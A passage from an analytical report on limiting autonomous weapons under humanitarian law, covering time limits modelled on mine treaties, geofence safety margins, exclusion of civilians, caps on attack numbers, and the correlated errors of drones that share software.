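| Unanchored contact mines at sea (1907) | The person who laid them ceases to control them | Harmless within 1 hour | No figure |
| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines (1996), self-destruction | Emplacement | 30 days | 10% of activated mines |
| The same mines, with back-up self-deactivation | Emplacement | 120 days | 1 in 1,000 activated mines |

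Thirty days is far too long for a user's assessment to stay accurate. Even at the rate assumed above for the open sea, one relevant change every ten days, the assessment would have only a 5% chance of holding for a month. The thirty-day limit on mines shortens the period of danger so that fewer mines are left when people return to their fields. States should not use it to decide how long someone can rely on a single assessment of an area, because it was never meant for that purpose.

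Under the protocol, supervision can replace a timer or a physical barrier. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand do not have to destroy or deactivate themselves if the army fences and marks the area, monitors it to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before leaving. Some directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, need no marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays in the immediate vicinity and soldiers monitor the area.

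The protocol is looser on remotely delivered mines that target vehicles, which need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Their back-up must stop them from working as mines once they no longer serve their military purpose, but the protocol sets no number of days and no maximum failure rate for this. The ICRC's proposed back-up for autonomous weapons follows this wording closely. It is stricter because it leaves out "to the extent feasible", but it also sets no time limit or failure rate. An army could therefore argue that the military purpose of closing a road lasts as long as the war.

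### What happens when the time runs out

The protocol defines three ways for a mine to stop working. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. Self-deactivation also makes it inoperable, by irreversibly using up an essential component such as a battery.

Each way of disabling an autonomous weapon when its time runs out has drawbacks. A drone that blows itself up may injure people underneath it, so where it explodes matters as well as when. A neutralised drone leaves explosives that a child might find. A battery may run down hours too late. A drone could also stop attacking and fly back, or keep circling while it waits for a person to make a new assessment. The search would then end on time, but the drone would remain dangerous until someone recovered or destroyed it.

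The timers on American scatterable mines include a safety margin. Soldiers could set most types to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to a 1998 Army field manual, the mines start destroying themselves after 80% of the set time. A mine set for four hours could therefore explode any time from 3 hours and 12 minutes, and none should remain after four hours. An autonomous weapon could use a similar margin and stop searching before the user's assessment reaches its maximum age.

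According to the same manual, between 2% and 5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended. The US Department of Defense, however, claimed that 99.99% self-destruct on schedule. Both figures appear in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The department also reported that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left no live mines behind.

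US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in that war. At the claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 should have remained. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977.

The contractor's count has at least one unexplained discrepancy. It includes 746 anti-tank mines of a type delivered by artillery, although the department reported firing only 432. Either the contractor misidentified some objects or the department's records were incomplete. The figures for Gator mines, which aircraft dropped, do not have this problem. US forces reported using 116,770, and the contractor found 1,046 in one sector alone. That is about 0.9% of the total, or roughly 90 times the claimed failure rate.

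The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated the mines' failure rate. Such confusion does not explain the gap, because the contractor counted almost 118,000 other unexploded submunitions separately from the 1,977 mines. GAO also noted that the department had offered no alternative data, and that the department's own programme manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and judged its records thorough and accurate. However, the count does not show why each mine failed, and some may never have armed properly, which is a different fault from a broken timer.

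Tests after the war also found failures. An Army study in July 2000 reported dud rates of over 7% for one type of anti-tank mine with short-duration fuzes and over 10% with long-duration fuzes. In a test of another system, 66 of 564 mines failed, though the testers classed only one of the failures they described as a hazardous dud. Bomb-disposal teams waited 22 days before approaching Gator mines, about one and a half times the longest setting of 15 days, in case some exploded late.

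Some officers did not trust the timers. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, because they did not want to risk their soldiers' lives on a promise that the mechanism would work. His account is second-hand, but GAO found similar reluctance in the military's own reports on the war.

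*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) found another large gap between tests and combat, this time for a cluster bomblet that many governments regarded as the best of its kind. The bomblet should explode on impact, and if it does not, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off shortly afterwards. Manufacturers and governments claimed a failure rate below 1%, but at three strike sites in southern Lebanon with enough data for firm conclusions, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

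Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and cluster munitions, published the study while states were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, so it had a stake in the question. But a former British bomb-disposal officer and the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment helped write the study. It also left out cases in which whole containers had failed to open properly, and counting those would have raised the failure rates.

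King and colleagues found that the impact fuze usually worked in tests on hard ground, so the self-destruct mechanism was seldom needed and the tests revealed little about it. In combat, collisions or ejection from the shell damaged some bomblets before they had armed, disabling both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism.

Such shared causes of failure matter for any rule that relies on a back-up. If 10% of mines fail to destroy themselves and the back-up independently fails in 1% of those, one in 1,000 still works, which matches the limit in the 1996 protocol. If the same damage can disable both mechanisms, multiplying the two rates underestimates how many mines still work. A battery that runs down is a better back-up because it disables the mine without needing the broken part to work. An electronic timer and an abort command that use the same computer could fail together.

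The failure rates for mines and bomblets do not apply directly to drones, which have different components and are not all ejected from artillery shells under extreme force. The rates also measure a different kind of failure. If a drone's timer fails, the drone could keep finding and striking targets until its battery or fuel runs out, relying on an assessment that its user meant to last only minutes, whereas a mine stays where it fell.

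## Limiting the area in which it may strike

If a drone's timer fails, a geofence can still stop it from striking a town 20 kilometres away. The geofence also determines which objects the weapon could encounter, and so which ones the user has to consider before activating it.

Boulanin and colleagues, like the ICRC, hold that an attack begins at activation. From then on, they argue, the weapon directly endangers any person or object in its area of operations that fits the target profile, even if its sensors have not yet detected them. The idea comes from a 1982 survey of members of a military-law society, who generally felt that laying a mine is an attack whenever the mine directly endangers someone. On this view, a user who sets a wider boundary endangers more people and objects at activation, wherever the weapon later flies.

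### How much ground a weapon can search

A drone flying in a straight line searches a strip of ground as wide as its sensor's view. If w is the width of the strip, v the drone's speed and T the time it spends searching, the area searched is

A = w × v × T

up to the total area inside the geofence. With an assumed strip 500 metres wide and a speed of 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour), a drone searches 90 square kilometres in an hour, or 45 in half an hour. The formula gives the most ground the drone could cover, since in practice its strips would overlap at the turns.

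Inside a geofence of 1 square kilometre, the same drone would cover the whole area in 40 seconds, and would pass over it 45 times in a half-hour search. Inside a geofence of 100 square kilometres, it would cover only 45 square kilometres in half an hour. If the drone chooses its own route, the user still has to assess all 100 square kilometres, because nobody knows at launch which 45 it will search. If the route were programmed in advance, the user would only have to assess the strip along it.

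### How many civilian objects could match by mistake

The number of mistakes to expect depends on how many civilian objects look like the target. If ρ is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre, A the area searched and p the chance that the weapon wrongly matches any one of them to its target profile, the expected number of false matches is

E = ρ × A × p

The figures in this table are assumptions, with p set at 1%.

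| Area searched | Look-alike vehicles per km² | Look-alikes in the area | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² of countryside | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 100 km² of countryside | 5 | 500 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 km² of town | 500 | 500 | 5 | 99% |

The contents of an area matter as much as its size. One square kilometre of town produces as many false matches as 100 square kilometres of countryside. Yet a treaty that allowed searches of up to 1 square kilometre anywhere would permit a search of the town and forbid a search of 2 square kilometres of empty desert.

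A drone that explodes on its target can strike only once, so it hits the first vehicle it identifies as a target, rightly or wrongly. Suppose each area also contains one enemy vehicle, which the drone would always recognise, and the drone comes across the vehicles in random order. It would hit the enemy vehicle about 98% of the time in the single square kilometre of countryside, but only about 20% of the time in the town, where it would otherwise hit a civilian vehicle.

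Average densities can also mislead when vehicles are clustered, because which part of the area is excluded can matter more than how much. Suppose 400 of the 500 vehicles in the large rural area stand in one 1-square-kilometre village. If the commander halves the area but keeps the village inside it, about 450 vehicles remain and the expected number of false matches falls only from 5 to 4.5. If the commander instead excludes only the village, which is 1% of the area, 100 vehicles remain and the expected number falls to 1.

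Boulanin and colleagues describe this kind of exclusion as a possible control on the weapon. Before launch, users could draw up a no-strike list that includes schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. This requires users to understand the area beforehand, and it works better for buildings than for people on the move. For example, a map drawn last year will not show a camp that displaced families set up last week.

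The formula assumes that the weapon examines each vehicle once. The drone that passes over 1 square kilometre 45 times has 45 chances to wrongly match each vehicle. If each pass carried an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of wrongly matching a given vehicle at least once would rise to 36%, and the drone would be expected to wrongly match 1.8 of the five vehicles instead of 0.05. If the software's mistakes came only from a vehicle's shape, which stays the same, repeated passes would not raise the probability. The actual probability is probably between these extremes, since the light and the viewing angle change from one pass to the next. A small geofence is therefore a weak safeguard if the search window is long.

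Each of the ICRC's proposed limits affects a different part of the formula. A limit on area reduces A. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature should reduce p, because such objectives tend to look less like civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that responds to the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is less likely to trigger such a weapon. Keeping civilians away reduces ρ. The expected number of false matches is the product of the three terms, so halving any one of them halves it, and a user can partly make up for a poor sensor by choosing a smaller or emptier area.

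The formula leaves out civilians near a genuine target. A weapon with a false-match rate of zero could still kill a family living next to the radar it strikes. The formula also depends on two numbers the user may not know. The value of p comes from tests that may not resemble the battlefield, and ρ can change between morning and evening. Vehicles that enter the area during the search also count, so a user who photographs five vehicles at launch has to add an estimate of how many more may arrive.

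It is unclear how low the expected number of false matches has to be. If it were five, the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon, so the search would clearly fail the ICRC's test. At 0.05, one search in twenty would produce a false match, and lawyers could disagree about whether a user should "reasonably expect" it. Boulanin and colleagues are stricter about target profiles that could cover vehicles used by both soldiers and civilians. They consider such profiles particularly worrying unless users have reliably excluded every civilian object of that type from the area.

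### How a geofence works

The operator first enters the boundary, for example by drawing a polygon on a digital map. The software stores the coordinates of its corners and of any no-strike areas inside it. If the operator types 34 minutes of latitude instead of 43, the boundary moves by about 17 kilometres, and a weapon that stays within it could still strike outside the intended area. Showing the stored boundary on a map to a second person before launch would catch most mistakes of this size.

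In flight, the drone estimates its own position from satellite signals, from motion sensors or by comparing camera images with a stored map. All of these methods leave some error, which can grow if, for instance, the drone loses satellite navigation. To control where it strikes, the drone must also estimate the target's position. It can calculate this from its own position and the direction and distance to the target, so errors in any of these estimates affect the calculated target position.

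The software then checks whether the target's estimated position lies inside the polygon. One common method is to draw a line outwards from the position and count how often it crosses the boundary. If the number of crossings is odd, the position is inside. The calculation is exact, but the position is an estimate, so a target that appears to be 10 metres inside the boundary may be 20 metres outside it.

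For this reason the weapon needs a safety margin. Assume that:

- its position estimate may be wrong by up to 30 metres
- it takes 2 seconds to react, during which it travels 100 metres at 50 metres per second
- its warhead can harm people up to 50 metres from the explosion

Together these require a margin of 180 metres along every side. In a square with sides of 1 kilometre, the weapon may strike only in an inner square with sides of 640 metres, which is 41% of the original area.

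| Side of the permitted square | Side left after the margin | Share of the area left |
|---|---|---|
| 360 m | 0 m | 0% |
| 500 m | 140 m | 8% |
| 1 km | 640 m | 41% |
| 2 km | 1,640 m | 67% |
| 10 km | 9,640 m | 93% |

A margin of fixed width removes a larger share of a small area than of a large one. With a margin of 180 metres on each side, a geofence 360 metres across leaves nowhere to strike, so an army that wanted to confine the weapon to a single compound would need a more precise weapon. The margin also gives a commander who wants to use the full square kilometre an incentive to cheat by drawing the boundary 180 metres further out on each side. The weapon might then harm people outside the area the commander had assessed.

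No-strike areas need the same margin, extending outward from their boundaries. A hospital site measuring 100 metres on each side needs an exclusion zone about 460 metres on each side. If the hospital were in the middle of the 640-metre inner square, the zone would cover about half of that square. In a town with several schools and clinics, the margins might leave nowhere that the weapon may strike.

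A conservative bound is a limit tight enough to hold even if the user's estimate of conditions is somewhat wrong. The sum meets that standard only if 30 metres is the largest likely position error. If 30 metres is the average, the drone will often be further off. A fixed margin also fails when the error grows during the flight. A position error of 200 metres would require a margin of 350 metres, leaving 9% of the square kilometre, and an error of 350 metres would leave nothing. A well-designed weapon would widen its margin as its estimated position became less certain, and stop attacking once no permitted area remained.

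Boulanin and colleagues list three possible responses for a weapon that leaves its set boundaries or malfunctions: stopping, destroying itself or returning to a specific area. Each depends on the weapon detecting that it has crossed the boundary. Returning also requires navigation, so a drone that cannot determine its position may be unable to return.

A moving target may be well inside the boundary when the drone starts its dive and leave before the drone arrives. A truck moving at 15 metres per second would travel 150 metres during a ten-second dive. A drone that checks the boundary only once, when it finds the match, would follow the truck out. The drone should therefore keep checking during the dive and break off if the truck gets too close to the edge. If it cannot break off, the margin in this example would have to grow from 180 to 330 metres, leaving about 12% of the square kilometre.

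### Limits on flight and limits on strikes

A geofence can restrict where a weapon flies or where it strikes. The ICRC recommended limits on "geographical scope", a phrase that could cover both. The two restrictions protect people in different ways, and a rule worded only in terms of "area" would let armies choose the less demanding one.

A limit on where a drone may strike still lets it fly over a village outside that area on its way to the front. Crossing other areas is often necessary because the launch site may be far from the targets. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that, if the enemy cannot interfere, a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than when it is armed and searching for targets. The drone could still crash in the village, or a software fault could make it start searching too early. Keeping it unarmed until it enters the strike area would reduce the second risk.

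A limit on flight alone may do little to restrict attacks. An autonomous gun bolted to a roof covers 12.6 square kilometres if it can hit targets 2 kilometres away in every direction. An aircraft that stays inside its boundary could still fire a missile at something outside. Many autonomous weapons are immobile, but this is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem unless their users also restrict the direction and range of fire.

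A limit on where the weapon may strike matters more for judging an attack than a limit on where it may fly, because the strike limit determines what the weapon could hit. A flight limit is useful as a back-up. It can keep a drone out of a neutral country's airspace, and outsiders can check it more easily, since radar can track where a drone flew but cannot show which objects its software would have attacked.

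Under the rule of proportionality, the user must also consider foreseeable harm beyond either limit. The ICRC sets no geographic cut-off for foreseeable indirect harm. For example, a drone might destroy a military train on a bridge inside the permitted area. If that bridge carries the only railway that brings food to a town 30 kilometres away, far outside the geofence, the commander should have considered the harm to the town.

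### How much one attack may cover

IHL sets no maximum area for an attack, but it restricts how an attacker may treat several targets in a populated place. Under Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I, a bombardment is indiscriminate if it treats "a number of clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town or village as a single objective (ICRC, 2020). The rule also covers other areas with a similar concentration of civilians or civilian objects. It was adopted in 1977 with the area bombing of cities in the Second World War in mind.

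Suppose a town has a barracks at its northern end, an army radar at its southern end and 3 kilometres of housing in between. In the area bombardments of the past, an attacker would have shelled the whole town as one military target. The article forbids this even if the attacker is trying to destroy only the barracks and the radar. The attacker has to treat them as two objectives and assess the expected civilian harm around each.

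It is less clear how the article applies to an autonomous weapon. A commander might draw one geofence around the town and release a drone that strikes only objects matching its target profile. The commander could argue that this is not a bombardment of the town, because the drone will not strike the housing unless something there matches. That is a fair argument if the weapon makes very few false matches. But the article applies to bombardment "by any methods or means", and if the commander approved strikes anywhere in the town without considering the barracks and the radar separately, that is much the same mistake as the artillery officer's.

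The law on mines supports applying the rule to weapons that wait for a target. Under Article 3(9) of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a populated area "are not to be treated as a single military objective". This repeats the substance of Article 51(5)(a) without mentioning bombardment. A mine, like an autonomous drone, strikes whatever later triggers it, but states still thought that the person laying it should consider each objective separately. The ICRC explains the provision by the particular need to protect places where many civilians are present. States could adopt the same wording for drones if they wanted to settle the matter.

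Article 51(5)(a) does not forbid one boundary around two objectives if the commander assesses them separately. But this is much harder to do for an autonomous weapon, because the boundary also encloses the 3 kilometres of housing, where anything that resembles a target could trigger a strike. It is safer to draw separate small geofences around the barracks and the radar, so that the weapon may fly over the housing but not strike there.

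The article gives no distance within which an attacker may treat two objectives as one, so the threshold is open to argument. On one reasonable reading, objectives are clearly separated if the attacker can strike each on its own. More accurate weapons would then shrink the area that one attack may cover. An army with a drone accurate to 5 metres would have less justification for setting a single large boundary than an army with only inaccurate artillery.

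A geofence may be too coarse to comply with the law. With the 180-metre margin worked out above, a boundary has to be more than 360 metres wide to be usable. If the barracks and the radar were 200 metres apart, with a school between them, the operator could not draw two separate boundaries that kept the school safe. The commander would then need a weapon with a smaller margin, or one that a person guides to each target.

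The rule in Article 51(5)(a) against treating separate objectives as one applies only where civilians are concentrated, so two radars 3 kilometres apart in an empty desert could lie inside the same boundary. Other rules still apply there. The ICRC counts attacks whose effects the user cannot control "in time or space" as indiscriminate, so a commander could not release a weapon over a whole desert without knowing what it might encounter.

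Some states prefer to weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The rule against treating separate objectives as one still applies, because the combined advantage of several strikes does not determine whether they have the same target. Two radars in different districts of a city remain two objectives even if both are attacked to disable the same air-defence network.

The 1907 convention on sea mines tried to limit where mines could be laid according to the attacker's purpose. It forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coasts and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. A navy can avoid this ban by naming any second purpose, such as keeping enemy warships in port. Article 51(5)(a) is harder to avoid because it depends mainly on what is in the area, which others can check afterwards.

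### Keeping civilians out

A geofence confines a weapon's strikes to an area but doesn't keep civilians out of it. For some landmines, the law requires armies to do both. When an army relies on a guarded perimeter instead of self-destruction for hand-laid anti-personnel mines, Amended Protocol II requires "the effective exclusion of civilians". The perimeter markings must be distinct, durable and visible to anyone about to enter, and the army must take all feasible measures to stop people from removing, defacing or hiding them.

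The standard requires that civilians actually be kept out. A fence with a hole or a fallen sign would not meet it, which is why soldiers must also monitor the area. In the formula for false matches, a geofence limits A, whereas an effective fence brings ρ close to zero. The fence also protects bystanders, whom the formula leaves out.

The protocol's fencing rules depend on soldiers being able to reach the perimeter. The protocol generally treats mines delivered by artillery or aircraft separately, but mines thrown less than 500 metres by a land-based launcher fall outside that category if the army follows the fencing rules. Troops can plausibly fence an area that close to them. But the user of a drone that searches 40 kilometres behind enemy lines has no soldiers there to put up a fence or watch it.

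The duty to keep up the perimeter also lapses if enemy military action forces an army to give up control of the area or directly makes compliance impossible. The army must resume its duties if it regains control, and enemy forces that take over the area must maintain or establish the same protections "to the maximum extent feasible". Protection may matter most in the meantime, because civilians fleeing the fighting could come across live mines that nobody is guarding.

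A mine stays armed when its guards leave, but engineers could design an autonomous drone to stop attacking once the people watching its perimeter no longer confirm that the area is clear. States could therefore apply the duty to exclude civilians to such drones without the exception for lost control. The GGE's draft text so far includes only part of this idea, in a clause about a "defined perimeter".

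Boulanin and colleagues conclude that fencing and warning signs around minefields proved ineffective at reducing the risks to civilians. This evidence applies only partly to drones, because soldiers might have to close an area to civilians for only an hour while a drone searches it. But a fence that takes a day to build is of little use for a drone operation that commanders plan in twenty minutes.

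The protocol is weaker on booby-traps and on devices that soldiers place by hand and set off by timer or remote control. In a town where ground combat is neither under way nor apparently imminent, an army may use them if it either places them on or close to a military objective or protects civilians with measures such as sentries, warnings or fences. A device next to a barracks therefore needs no fence under this provision. Once ground combat begins, this restriction no longer applies, although the general duty to take feasible precautions still applies. If states copied this model for autonomous weapons, civilians would have the least protection in towns where armies were fighting.

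Whether an army could police an autonomous weapon's area depends mainly on where it is. The open sea is the most promising place, a desert is possible with constant observation, and an inhabited city is hardly realistic. At sea, a navy can declare an exclusion zone, watch it by radar and warn approaching ships and aircraft by radio. A large ship is easy to see and takes time to arrive, though a small fishing boat may have no working radio. In a desert, an army can see a long way and few people live there, but guarding a square with sides of 10 kilometres would take 20 posts, one every 2 kilometres. Aerial surveillance could replace some of them if somebody could stop the weapon when a herder's truck appeared. In a city, a square with sides of only 1 kilometre could have 40 streets leading into it if one crossed the boundary every 100 metres, and thousands of people might already live inside.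 An army would have to move them out and check every building before it could claim that the area was empty.

Even at sea, an exclusion zone can fail to protect civilians. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and colleagues cite this as a case in which operators placed too little trust in an automated air-defence system and ignored or overrode correct information. The case shows that civilian aircraft can pass over water where warships are fighting, and that crews cannot always recognise them by radar alone. It does not show how an autonomous weapon would have behaved, because people on board the ship made the decision.

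An exclusion zone also does not make everything inside it a lawful target. Boulanin and colleagues stress that controls on the environment do not release users from their duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. A fishing crew that misses a radio warning is still civilian, and so is an elderly couple who refuse to leave their flat. Even if the army has clearly marked the zone's edge, a user who knows or should expect that such people have stayed behind cannot treat the area as empty.

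## Limiting the number of weapons and attacks

The drones in the earlier examples explode on their targets, so each can strike the wrong thing only once. An aircraft with twenty missiles, or twenty drones launched together, could strike the wrong thing twenty times. The ICRC recommended a limit on "scale of use" for reasons like this, but "scale" can refer to several quantities.

### What "scale" can mean

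A limit on scale could apply to:

- the number of weapons an army releases together
- the number of attacks each weapon may make
- the total explosive force
- how often the army repeats the operation

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Operation | Weapons released together | Attacks each may make | Most attacks possible | Total explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty drones with one 5 kg warhead each | 20 | 1 | 20 | 100 kg |
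| One aircraft with twenty 5 kg missiles | 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 kg |
| One aircraft with two 250 kg bombs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 500 kg |
| The twenty drones, with a new batch every day for a week | 20 at a time | 1 | 140 | 700 kg |

A rule of one attack per weapon would allow the twenty drones but forbid the aircraft with twenty missiles, although both could hit the same number of vehicles. Under a limit on total explosive, the two bombs would count as five times worse than the twenty drones, although the drones could hit ten times as many wrong targets. Explosive weight is also a poor guide to the area affected. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so ten 5 kg warheads cover about twice as much ground as one 50 kg warhead.

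The ICRC uses "scale" mainly to mean the number of attacks. It argued in its 2021 background paper that the more strikes a weapon can make, the greater the risk that circumstances will change and the user's judgement at launch will no longer hold. The paper also uses the phrase "scale of force" without explaining it. That phrase could include the size of the warhead.

Read literally, the 2021 paper's limit on strikes applies to each weapon separately, so a hundred drones that can each strike once would satisfy a limit of one strike. The ICRC (2026) calls for limits on the "scale and geographic scope of operation", wording that makes it easier to count all the weapons in an operation together. The GGE's draft text refers to the "number of engagements".

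*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre's report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, considers the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition and the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time.

### Why identical weapons repeat each other's mistakes

On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, eight of the jets lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line. Scharre, who heard the story from a retired Air Force general, uses it to show how software can react to its surroundings in ways that testing missed. It also shows why the number of weapons matters, because all eight jets ran the same software and crossed the same line, so having more than one gave no protection against the fault.

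The same can happen when many autonomous weapons share software. Suppose they make N attacks in total, and p is the chance that any one attack hits something it should not. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two attacks. (In the formula for false matches, ρ was the density of look-alikes.) The variance of the number of mistaken attacks is then

Variance = N · p(1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

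Variance measures how widely results spread around their average, and its square root is the standard deviation. A correlation of 0 means that a mistake in one attack does not make a mistake in another more likely, while a correlation of 1 means that either every attack goes wrong or none does.

The formula adds two terms. Each attack contributes p(1 − p) on its own, which gives N · p(1 − p). Each attack also shares some risk of error with the other N − 1, which adds N(N − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p). If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the second term disappears.

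With 100 attacks and a 2% chance of error in each, the expected number of mistakes is 2, whether or not errors are correlated. The standard deviation is 1.4 if errors are independent and 7.8 if the correlation between any two errors is 0.3. A commander who looked only at the expected number would miss this difference.

A correlation of about 0.3 could arise if the software made no mistakes in fifteen operations out of sixteen but often made them in the sixteenth, because snow had covered the vehicles. If each attack in the snow had a 32% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, a hundred attacks would produce about 32 mistakes, an average of two per operation across all sixteen.

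| How errors arise in 100 attacks | Standard deviation | Chance of no mistakes | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.4 | 13% | 0.003% |
| From a flaw that appears in one operation in sixteen | 7.8 | 94% | 6% |
| All together or not at all | 14 | 98% | 2% |

Correlated errors make most operations look better and a few much worse. They are also harder to find in tests. If an army ran ten trial operations, there would be a 52% chance that none took place in the conditions that expose the flaw, in which case the army would see a perfect record.

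The value of 0.3 is an assumption. A manufacturer could not measure ρ once and apply that value everywhere, because ρ depends on what the attacks have in common, such as software, weather and enemy deception. Scharre describes an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) in which image-recognition software labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. An enemy who found such a pattern for a weapon's software could paint it on many decoys and fool every weapon that uses that software.

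An army could lower the correlation by using a mix of weapons with different sensors and software. This would help less if the suppliers had trained their software on the same images, and a mix would also be harder to maintain and understand.

Scharre contrasts this with human error, arguing that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. His argument is mostly convincing, but human errors are not independent either. One false intelligence report could send ten aircrews to bomb the same school. The difference is that a crew who see children in the playground can break off and warn the others.

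### Damage done before anyone can intervene

Scharre's central concept is damage potential, the damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the speed of attack, the weapon's reach and the time a person needs to notice the failure and respond.

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars and assumes that they could all use the same sensor and software. Two of them exist and two are hypothetical:

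- HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area.
- Harpy is a loitering munition that can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but can strike only once.
- A semi-autonomous drone would search a wide area and ask a person to approve each strike.
- A fully autonomous drone would search for perhaps 8 to 24 hours, fire several missiles without asking and then return to base.

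Suppose the shared software starts to mistake civilian objects for radars. A HARM has little time or space in which to find a wrong target, and the pilot can stop firing after the first mistake. An operator who has launched several Harpys can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. The person supervising the semi-autonomous drone can refuse the next strike, but the fully autonomous drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

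Human approval doesn't guarantee that the first strike is correct. Scharre calls the person a fail-safe who can keep a failure from continuing. The comparison is based on reasoning about how the weapons work rather than on accident records, and the report deliberately leaves legal questions aside. But its main point needs little data, because with the same software and surroundings, a weapon that can attack ten times without approval can do more damage than one that must stop after each attack.

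A supervisor who can only interrupt the weapon may be too slow. Patriot air-defence batteries had human crews when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If a weapon attacks every two seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to recognise a failure and press the stop button, the weapon can make ten more attacks. A cap of five attacks would stop it within ten seconds, without anyone having to react.

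Scharre is most worried about many weapons failing together. Even if each weapon were less likely to fail than one under human control, a shared failure could cause heavy civilian casualties, the mass killing of friendly troops or unintended escalation. By this reasoning, an army has to limit how many weapons with the same software are active at once, as well as each weapon's ammunition.

### Swarms

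A limit on scale works against one of the military reasons for autonomy that the ICRC lists, which is to use more weapons than there are operators to control them. A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate with each other. If one person had to approve every strike by a swarm of fifty drones, the army would lose much of the advantage of having fifty.

Coordination can also change the correlation between errors. Suppose one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and reports its position to the others. If they don't check the report, several drones may attack the bus because of a single error. Scharre also notes that groups of simple machines can show collective behaviour, as ants and bees do, and that this can surprise operators. Testing one drone at a time would not reveal this behaviour.

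But a swarm can also use several drones to check a target. Engineers could require two drones to identify a vehicle separately before either attacks it. If each wrongly identifies a civilian vehicle 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.04% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong about 0.6% of the time (p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate and ρ is the correlation). That is still lower than the 2% for one drone, but about sixteen times higher than if the errors were independent. Viewing the vehicle from another angle or with another type of sensor would probably help more than adding a third identical drone.

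A cap on attacks is also harder to enforce for a swarm. If twenty drones may make five attacks between them, they need a shared count, and a drone that loses its link will not receive the updated count when the others have used all five. The army could instead arm only five drones and use the other fifteen to search. This cap would hold even if the enemy jammed every link.

States would also have to decide how to count attacks. If three drones strike one truck, a rule could count one target or three attacks. Counting targets would let an army send twenty drones at a single truck, and each extra explosion could kill more people if the truck were parked beside a market. Counting every drone that strikes avoids this problem and is easier to check afterwards.

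### What a cap guarantees

A cap of five attacks allows at most five mistaken attacks, regardless of the surroundings or how correlated the errors are. In the snow example, 100 attacks would produce about 32 mistakes, while five attacks would produce between zero and five, with an average of 1.6.

Limits on time and area do not by themselves cap the number of attacks. An aircraft could fire all twenty of its missiles in ten minutes. A geofence around 1 square kilometre of town might contain 500 vehicles that resemble the target. To estimate how many of them the weapon would attack, the user has to make assumptions about the traffic, the software and the enemy.

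A gun that has to wait at least a minute between attacks is a partial exception, because a ten-minute window limits it to about ten attacks wherever the army uses it. But the waiting time is itself a limit on the number of attacks, expressed as a rate.

Of the three limits, only a cap bounds the number of mistakes without assumptions about the surroundings, but it does not bound the harm those mistakes cause. Five missiles that hit empty delivery vans may kill nobody, while five that hit buses with 50 passengers each could kill 250 people. Correct attacks can also kill civilians, such as a family beside a targeted radar. A smaller warhead reduces the number of people within reach of each explosion, but to estimate the harm the user still has to know who is likely to be there.

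A cap also does not make an individual attack lawful if the user has no good reason to think the target profile will exclude school buses.

The guarantee also depends on how the army enforces the cap. A software counter can fail, perhaps because of the same fault that makes the weapon choose the wrong targets. Loading only five missiles is more reliable, and an inspector could confirm it before take-off.

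Repeated launches are the largest gap in these limits. Twenty launches with five attacks each add up to 100 attacks. If they all take place in the snow and nobody examines the results, the expected number of mistakes is still 32. If someone checks after each launch and stops the operation once they find a mistake, the expected total falls to about two, because there is an 85% chance that the first launch will reveal the flaw.

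This suggests that much of a cap's value comes from the pause it creates. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every mistake, but that may be difficult far behind enemy lines, especially if the drone that took the last picture of the target has exploded. A rule could bar the army from launching again until it had found out what it hit and assessed the results.

### The limit on submunitions in the law on cluster munitions

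States have already included a numerical threshold in a treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives called submunitions. One attack may scatter hundreds or many thousands of submunitions, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an online introduction to the treaty of that name. Many fail to explode on impact and can kill people years later. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and that the treaty had 124 member countries in September 2026.

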